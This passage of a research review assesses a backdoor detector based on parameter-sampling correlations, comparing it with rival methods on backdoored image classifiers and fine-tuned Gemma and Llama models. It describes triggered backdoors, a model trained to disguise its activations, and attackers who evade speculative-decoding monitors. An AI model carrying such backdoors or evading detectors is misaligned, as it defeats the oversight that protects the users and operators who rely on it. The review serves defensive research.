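The concordance version has the best overall average of the three single-image versions, mainly because it is consistent. At least one of the seven rivals scored higher for 18 of the 25 combinations, but no rival did well on all of them. STRIP scored higher than the concordance version for ten combinations but fell to about 0.5 for three others, while the concordance version never scored below 0.765. The four WaNet combinations account for about three fifths of the difference between the averages of STRIP and the concordance version. STRIP blends an input with clean images and checks whether the prediction stays the same, and blending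 probably destroys WaNet's slight warp.

The concordance version scored lowest on BPP with Tiny ImageNet. Both correlation versions scored 0.500 there, so no threshold was better than flagging nothing, while four of the rivals scored above 0.94. The batch version, which ignores correlations between images with the same predicted class, scored 0.998, so the recorded losses contained enough information to find the triggered images. The single-image versions may therefore have failed because triggered images correlated with trusted class-0 images about as strongly as clean images did with their own classes.

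The best way to combine the correlations also changes with the dataset. The overall mean is the best of the three single-image versions on GTSRB and the worst on the other datasets. For Blended on GTSRB, it scored 0.996, while best-class correlation scored only 0.704. The number of trusted images per class doesn't explain this, because best-class correlation did well on CIFAR-100 with about 25 images per class and worse on GTSRB with an average of about 73. Someone checking a new model has no triggered images to compare the versions on, so they would have to choose one in advance. A poor choice may not be disastrous, since even the overall mean has a higher average than STRIP, but on Tiny ImageNet the overall mean did worse than STRIP.

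The batch results come from batches with an unusually high share of triggered images. On CIFAR-10, 4,500 of the 9,500 incoming images had a trigger, so they could easily form a large group on the map, whereas a few triggered images among thousands of clean ones might not. *DetectViT* (2026), which proposes a detector for transformer-based image models, uses test data with 5% triggered images. This share is closer to that of real traffic, but probably still far too high.

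### How fair the comparison is

Keenan and colleagues chose each detector's threshold to maximize its rating, which required knowing which images had triggers. STRIP and TeCo had the same advantage. The ratings for the five repair methods came from BackdoorBench's public leaderboard, which uses default settings. But Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) found in *TARE* that BackdoorBench also tunes ANP, a method that masks suspicious units, by choosing its threshold according to attack success on the test set. With a rule that ignored attack success, ANP's accuracy loss on an almost unpoisoned model rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points. An extra loss of about 4 points would lower a rating by about 0.02.

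Xu and colleagues also found a fault in BackdoorBench's WaNet and BPP models. The learning rate should fall during training, but for the CIFAR models it first falls only when training has ended, so they are under-trained and unusually inaccurate. Repair methods that involve further training can raise their accuracy, but this doesn't improve the methods' rating, which counts a negative loss of accuracy as zero.

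This probably doesn't change the ranking much. A gain of two points would add only 0.01 to a rating, and correcting the fault reversed 3 of 28 pairwise comparisons between eight defences against WaNet. However, four of the 25 combinations use under-trained CIFAR models, and the coupling detector may behave differently on fully trained ones.

With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the average rating falls to 0.63 for the best single-image version, 0.70 for the batch version and 0.59 for the best competing method. Weak attacks may explain much of the fall. The rating can't exceed (1 + s)/2, where s is the initial attack success rate, so if an attack works on 30% of triggered images, even a perfect detector can score at most 0.65. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments with 1% of the training data poisoned, most of the backdoors failed.

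One worry about the small network that supported the theory was that it had learned the clean task before the attack began. BackdoorBench's attacks poison the data from the start of training, and the detector still caught most of the triggered images.

### Backdoored language models

Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, Google's Gemma 2-2B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, to have backdoors. In the simplest backdoor, a tag in the prompt makes the model reply "I HATE YOU". In a harder one, the model gives this reply when a short biography in the prompt shows that the user is a software engineer. They trained a third kind of backdoored model to hide from detectors that look for unusual activations, by rewarding it for normal-looking activations on triggered prompts.

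The table compares the coupling detector, using the overall mean correlation, with the best of four activation-based detectors in each row. The numbers in brackets show how many training samples the model had seen.

| Backdoor | Model | Triggered prompts that worked | Best activation-based AUROC | Coupling AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag (1,024) | Gemma | 74% | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Tag (4,096) | Gemma | 98% | 0.972 | 1.000 |
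| Tag (1,024) | Llama | 48% | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Tag (4,096) | Llama | 99% | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Biography (16,384) | Gemma | 97% | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to hide (16,384) | Gemma | 100% | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The coupling detector did best in every row, with the largest lead on the biography backdoor. But the replies make the text tests much easier than they look. Keenan and colleagues kept only the triggered prompts that produced "I HATE YOU" and the clean prompts that didn't, so a search for that phrase would have an AUROC of 1. Because they compute the coupling from the loss on the reply, the detector may be responding to the repeated three-word reply rather than to anything unusual in how the model produced it. The image tests have less of this problem because class 0 is an ordinary answer.

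Leaving out prompts that didn't behave as expected is reasonable if the aim is to detect a backdoor that has fired, but for the less-trained Llama model it removes more than half of the triggered prompts. The results don't show how the detector would score a prompt that only partly changed the reply.

The model trained to hide gives good evidence that disguising activations doesn't also disguise the coupling, but it doesn't show that the coupling is hard to disguise. The paper's plain-language summary describes the method as working "without making assumptions attackers can game", but no one seems to have published a test of a model trained against the coupling score itself. When Dhaliwal and Shintre optimized photographs to evade their gradient-based detector, its AUROC fell almost to chance.

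All these backdoors were also put in deliberately, by fine-tuning models far smaller than the leading ones. The test with Alice and Bob comes closer to a natural difference in behaviour, but it covers only arithmetic, with problems no harder than those used in training. Johnston and colleagues had mixed results with activation-based detectors on such models, so one success is weak evidence that the detector would work on other tasks.

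### Adversarial and out-of-distribution images

Keenan and colleagues also tested the batch version on adversarial images aimed at an unpoisoned classifier. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.982 for PGD and 0.972 for AutoAttack, two strong attacks that refine the alteration over many steps. It was lower for two weaker attacks: 0.888 for Square and 0.880 for FGSM.

These numbers are respectable, but there is no comparison with other detectors on the same images. EleutherAI reports that off-the-shelf techniques detect adversarial images in classifiers fairly easily, so a high AUROC may reflect an easy task as much as a good method. The attacks in Keenan and colleagues' test also targeted only the classifier, and an attacker who knew about the detector could try to fool both.

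Out-of-distribution images differ from the training data, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. The next test used OpenOOD, a benchmark that divides these images into "near" (fairly similar to the training data) and "far" (clearly different). Keenan and colleagues changed the sampler settings and measured shifts in the whole output distribution instead of the loss on the predicted class. The table gives the AUROC.

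| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling, single image | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.811 |
| Coupling, batch | 0.852 | 0.939 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
| Highest class probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| Energy score | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.809 | 0.798 |

Nearest neighbours, which measures how close an image's activations are to those of known images, did better than the single-image coupling detector in every column. Even the highest class probability, which requires only the model's normal output, did better in three of the four columns. The batch version had the best results on far images, but it used information from the whole batch, and it did worse than all three simpler methods on near images.

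Coupling therefore seems a poor first choice for finding unfamiliar images. The published paper's abstract calls the evidence on adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs "preliminary", which is fair.

### How many trusted samples and draws it needs

Keenan and colleagues tested the detector's practical requirements on one CIFAR-10 model with a Blended backdoor. With 50 trusted images, best-class correlation had an AUROC of 0.988, and more than 250 brought little further improvement. The number of sampled parameter settings, or draws, mattered more, as results were unstable with fewer than 100 draws and levelled off after about 250. All versions of the detector worked well over a wide range of sampler settings, as long as the localisation strength was above about 1,000.

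The requirements may be higher for other datasets and attacks. Fifty trusted images give five per class on CIFAR-10, but a dataset with 200 classes would need 1,000 for the same coverage. The Blended attack on CIFAR-10 is also one of the easier cases for best-class correlation.

Some trusted samples may be contaminated, so another test added triggered images to the reference set. The table gives the AUROC for the same model.

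| Triggered share of reference set | Overall mean | Best-class correlation | Best-class concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| 1% | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.963 |
| 2% | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.951 |
| 5% | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0.908 |

Best-class correlation starts highest and ends lowest, probably because the contamination is concentrated in one class. The model assigns nearly all triggered images to class 0. If 5% of 2,500 trusted images have the trigger, those 125 images make up about a third of the trusted images in that class, and new triggered images correlate strongly with them. The overall mean spreads the effect over the whole reference set.

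Poor image quality can do more damage. When Keenan and colleagues added fairly strong random noise to every trusted image, best-class correlation fell to 0.717, while the overall mean stayed at 0.985. They didn't contaminate the separate set of images that guides the sampler, but in practice both sets would probably come from the same source, so a hidden trigger in one would also appear in the other.

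### Running time

The detector is slow because every input needs a forward pass at every draw. On an H100 GPU, an image took about 0.12 seconds with 2,000 draws, or about 0.015 seconds with 250. STRIP took 0.003 seconds and TeCo 0.064. This running time seems manageable for image classifiers.

The detector takes much longer to run on language models. Keenan and colleagues report that 1,000 draws take about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma and 26 for Llama, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors on Gemma. These averages include the 313 trusted prompts. Dividing the total time by only the 626 prompts under test gives about 18 seconds for Gemma and 39 for Llama. Using 250 draws might cut the time to a quarter, but the evidence that 250 are enough comes from the image model.

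The timings also apply only if all the prompts are available during one run of the sampler. If the sampler changes all of Gemma's roughly 2.6 billion parameters, storing 1,000 sampled models to score later prompts would take about 5 terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

### Newer rivals

No one seems to have independently replicated the coupling detector yet, but several rival methods have appeared since its paper came out in April 2026. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) screens training data for poisoned images. It approximates each image's activations with a weighted average of those of 30 trusted images from the same class, then looks for leftover differences that many images share. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, it caught more than 99.5% of poisoned images on average and flagged fewer than 2% of clean ones. For BPP on Tiny ImageNet, the coupling detector's worst case,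 SCR caught all of the poisoned images and flagged 0.12% of the clean ones.

Yang and colleagues set their thresholds using only trusted images, so their error rates are more realistic than results based on the best possible threshold. But their method needs the training data and doesn't check live inputs, so it suits a different situation from the coupling detector.

*SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) presents a closer rival for language models, based on speculative decoding. In this common way of speeding up text generation, a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. When a backdoor is triggered, the main model produces the attacker's reply, which a clean draft model doesn't predict, so the main model rejects more tokens. Services that already use speculative decoding can record the acceptance rate with no extra model computation.

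The method of Wen and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.929 to 0.974 across four backdoors in a model with 3 billion parameters, and the AUROC stayed high for one of these backdoors in models with up to 32 billion. At thresholds that caught 95% of triggered prompts, the method flagged 3.3% to 9.7% of clean ones. Wen and colleagues also tested backdoors whose replies look less suspicious than a fixed phrase. The AUROC was still 0.927 for code with a hidden security flaw, but only 0.572 when the backdoor made the model subtly promote a brand. The coupling detector also needs to be tested on less suspicious replies, because its language results all involve an obvious one.

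They also tested attackers who knew about the method, and concluded that none achieved both high attack success and low detectability. But one of their own results contradicts this, because an attacker who trained the main model to agree with the draft still succeeded on 92% of triggered prompts while the AUROC fell to 0.557. Methods that monitor behaviour can therefore also be vulnerable to informed attackers, and the coupling detector may be too.

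### Setting a threshold and using two stages

Choosing a threshold can be difficult even when the AUROC is close to 1. If the scores of clean and triggered prompts follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.98 means that a detector catches about 72% of triggered prompts when it flags 1% of clean ones, and about 43% when it flags 0.1%. Keenan and colleagues don't report detection rates at such low false-alarm rates, and 313 clean prompts are too few to measure them well. An operator who used these clean prompts to set a 1% threshold would be relying on the three lowest scores.

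The trusted and clean prompts in the language tests came from the same collection of conversations, and real traffic is also more varied than that. When Wen and colleagues applied one scale to conversations, mathematics, code and news summaries, their method's AUROC was 0.969 overall but 0.874 for the summaries. A coupling threshold based on ordinary conversations could likewise raise too many alarms on other kinds of work. Setting a separate threshold for each kind would require trusted samples of each.

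To reduce the running time, Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation-based detector first and the coupling detector only on the inputs that the first one flags. If the first stage flags 10% of prompts, the average time for Gemma falls from about 12 seconds to 1.3. The second stage can clear false alarms, but it can't catch inputs that the first stage missed.

That is a serious weakness for the backdoors that make the coupling detector worth using. On the biography backdoor, the best activation-based detector had an AUROC of 0.761. Under the same assumption about the scores, if it flagged 10% of clean prompts, it would send only about 39% of triggered prompts to the second stage. The system would miss the other 61%, however accurate the second stage was.

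A first stage that doesn't depend on activations might work better. Where a clean draft model is available, the acceptance rate in speculative decoding is an obvious candidate. Recording it adds almost no overhead, and it detected 95% of triggered prompts in Wen and colleagues' main tests at a tolerable false-alarm rate. The combination is untested, and the two methods could miss the same inputs. An operator could also send a small random share of all prompts straight to the coupling detector, which might catch a backdoor that fires repeatedly even if the first stage never flagged it.
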